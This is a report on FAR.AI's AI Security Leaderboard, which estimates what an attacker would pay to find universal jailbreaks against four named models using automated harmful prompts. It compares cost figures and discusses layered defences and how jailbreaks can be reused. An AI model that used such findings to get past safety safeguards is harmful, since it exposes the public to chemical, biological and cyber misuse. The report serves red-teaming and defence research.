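In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models by the cost of attacking them instead of the time it takes. FAR.AI attacked the models with several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal attack, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

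| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack across all areas, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; above $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; above $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI credits the results of the two strongest models to over a year of investment in layered defences, which can include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and programs that monitor a model's reasoning. The test measures each system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the filters contribute. But it suggests that the poor results of small, separate classifiers don't apply directly to a complete system.

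The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol concern the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, not whether one exists. Both models may also answer some individual harmful requests, since an attack that works on only half of such requests wouldn't count as universal. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. They also cover only the cost of finding a jailbreak. An attacker can reuse or share it until the developer blocks it, so later users may pay almost nothing.
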